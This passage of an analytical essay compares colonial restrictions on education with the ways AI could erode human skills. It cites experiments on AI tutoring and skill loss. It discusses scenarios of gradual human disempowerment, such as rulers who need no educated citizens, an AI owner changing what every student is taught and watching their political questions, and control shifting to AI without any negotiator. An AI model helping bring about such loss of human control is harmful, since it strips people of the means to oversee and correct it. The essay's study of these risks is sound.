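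Education affects whether people could regain influence they had lost to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so temporary dependence on AI does not qualify. A society in which many people still understood its laws, machines and AI systems would have a better chance of recovering.

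Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skills to fall early, a decline they call "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to pay for the training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

Writers who compare AI with colonialism usually focus on something other than schools. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) is about communities losing out to a powerful few, and *Decolonial AI* (2020) is about how algorithms affect resources, behaviour and discrimination across societies. Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* comes closer, describing a gap between people who possess knowledge and people who have little. Kulveit and colleagues' nearest comparison is with Indigenous cultures in North America,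 which they describe as flourishing in some ways but marginal within modern states. The comparisons with colonial schools below are therefore inferences from the history, not claims by these writers.

### Rulers who do not need educated people

Colonial governments feared educated subordinates but needed some. According to Kulveit and colleagues, modern states also expanded public education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government with sufficiently capable AI might not need these workers or soldiers.

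*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future state living on AI profits with present states that live on oil or minerals. Rulers of such states earn little from their citizens' work, so they gain little from educating them. Drago and Laine argue that parents might still want human teachers, but nobody powerful would have an incentive to fund the schools.

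The colonial cases give this argument some support. The Dutch, who could not staff the Indies from home, let some Indonesians reach university. Belgium and Portugal could send enough of their own people, and they educated very few Africans beyond primary school. But these are only three empires, and they differed in wealth and politics too.

The Congo is also a counterexample, since its missions taught far more children than the state needed. Schooling can therefore continue under an indifferent ruler if someone else wants to provide it.

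Drago and Laine acknowledge exceptions among oil states too. Norway has used its oil wealth for its people, which they credit to the strong democracy it had before it found oil. Oman's rulers expanded public services under the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that autocrats with advanced AI would do the same, because surveillance and autonomous weapons would make a revolt much less threatening.

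Colonial rulers depended on local soldiers as well as clerks, so mutinies like those in the Sudan and the Congo were very dangerous to them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Automated forces would weaken that limit, and better schooling would not restore it.

All this assumes that AI becomes good enough to replace nearly everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped well short of full replacement, rulers would still need educated staff and face much the same problem as colonial governments.

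### Ways round a restriction

Congolese men studied in seminaries, Mondlane and Cabral studied abroad, and Indonesians set up private schools. These routes existed because colonial governments did not control every teacher.

AI could make such restrictions much easier to get around. Kulveit and colleagues note that it can offer mentoring and educational support on a scale that human teachers cannot match. With chatbots, a private school movement like Taman Siswa could teach as many pupils with far fewer teachers. A travel ban like Belgium's would do little to stop someone from studying law at home with an AI tutor.

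Much depends on who controls the AI tutor. The Congo had only a handful of state school inspectors, but the owner of a popular AI model could change what it teaches every student at once, and might be able to see which students were asking about politics. Competition between companies and countries would make such control harder, just as rival governments gave students from the Portuguese colonies somewhere else to study. Models that people can download and run on their own computers would also make it harder, because the developer cannot easily alter those copies.

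If one group or one system controlled AI everywhere, nobody could escape that control by studying abroad. Books would remain, and so would human teachers if people had kept training them.

Even a good education might not be enough to understand institutions run by AI. A colonial administration consisted of people following written rules, and an able clerk could learn how it worked. Kulveit and colleagues warn that laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complex for citizens to use without AI's help. Citizens would then lack the knowledge they needed even though nobody had withheld it.

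### No home country to withdraw to

When Belgium and Portugal gave up their colonies, both countries could survive without them, and their people were tired of paying to keep them or soon would have been.

AI systems that ran an economy would have no home country to return to. A small group of people commanding them would probably live among the people they ruled. The white settlers of Southern Rhodesia, who fought to keep control of a colony they regarded as home, are a closer parallel to either case than the Belgians.

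Colonies with hardly any graduates could still become independent because of decisions made elsewhere. The colonial record is less reassuring if nobody could decide to withdraw from AI control, because much more would then depend on what the people under it could do for themselves. If control shifted to AI gradually, there might not even be a ruler to negotiate with, since no single person or system would have taken control.

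A society that did regain control would also have trouble finding experienced staff. Botswana was able to keep its British officials for a time, but if people everywhere had lost the same skills, there would be no foreigners to hire. The society might have to keep using the AI systems. That could work if the problem had been the people in command of the systems, but it would be dangerous if the problem had been the systems themselves.

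### Skills lost through disuse

AI could reduce learning without any rule like Belgium's school quotas, because people may stop doing the tasks that used to teach them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) reports that medical educators call it "never-skilling" when trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire the skill.

Disuse might also provoke less resistance than a ban, because people who let a skill go, or never acquire it, cannot blame officials the way colonial graduates could for their blocked careers.

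*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how AI chatbots affected learning among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Knowledge at Wharton describes three groups of students in Turkey. During practice, one used an ordinary chatbot, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the control group had only textbooks and similar materials. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, released in 2023. The sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three school grades.

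While they had access, students with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48 percent higher than the control group's, and those with the hint-giving version earned grades 127 percent higher. When the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had used the ordinary one did 17 percent worse than the control group, which never had AI. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, but its advantage during practice did not carry over to unaided work, so grades earned with AI were a poor guide to what students had learned.

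In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a smaller experiment with adults. They gave 52 experienced Python programmers two tasks using Trio, a software library that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic, the AI company where they did the work, reports averages of 50 and 67 percent. The gap is large by any of these figures and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was also not significantly faster. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI system's work.

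The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
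| Started with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Apart from the top two people, the higher scorers did only about as well as the group without AI. The experiment took little more than an hour. It shows that people can finish a task without learning the skill behind it, but not that a whole profession will lose its skills. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with AI agents, which do most of a task themselves, because users no longer have to think through their questions.

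In the first of their early trials, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next trial, after stricter warnings. These were paid online workers with good reason to finish quickly, but many employees have the same incentive.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then some with help available on request, then more alone. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the last round. People who were struggling may have asked more often, which would explain part of the difference.

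*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This pattern did not hold for people linked to the teams for two elite contests. Among recent users who reached the university contest, those who shifted towards AI use tended to do better in work without AI. The study suggests that contests which prohibit AI select people who practise with it rather than let it replace their practice. It did not assign anyone to use AI, so other differences between the users could explain the pattern. If the study's explanation is right, heavy AI use could leave a small, highly skilled minority among many people who depend on AI, which would be closer to a colonial society than everyone losing skill equally.

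*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, is the broadest survey of the evidence. It draws on a collection of 1,686 papers and identifies 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them about students' own use of AI. AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test. American college students who used chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. Students often enjoyed learning more with AI but did not learn more, so they may not notice when it is teaching them little.

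Some of the gains lasted up to a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI tools produce long-term gains. That matters here because the worry is about what people will know decades from now. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the question is hard to answer because experiments can measure learning only in limited groups, while usage records cover huge numbers of people but do not show what anyone has learned. It also says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

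### AI as a way to widen education

No AI system is known to have withheld education to keep control. AI companies currently offer advanced teaching to people who could never have attended a university, and they gain customers by doing so. The Belgian authorities, by contrast, kept Lovanium from teaching law.

AI tutors can also teach well. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a trial in which students with a carefully designed tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made its students work through the reasoning themselves.

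Results in ordinary schools have been more modest. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of mathematics practice with more than 6,000 middle-school students. The trial found that AI tutoring could add something to standard learning software if it helped students learn from their mistakes. But the best results on a later test were only marginally significant and mostly involved material the students had practised. More enthusiastic summaries need some caution, because an audit described in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) found serious flaws in the studies that pool research on AI in education.

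The present danger from AI is much more like disuse than colonial restriction, and disuse is easier to correct while skilled people are still around. In the Turkish experiment, instructing the chatbot to give hints removed most of the harm. Schools can also hold examinations without AI, and employers can have trainees do some of the work themselves. Correction would be much harder after the existing experts had retired, because their replacements would need years of training, as Lovanium's first doctors did, even with excellent tutors.
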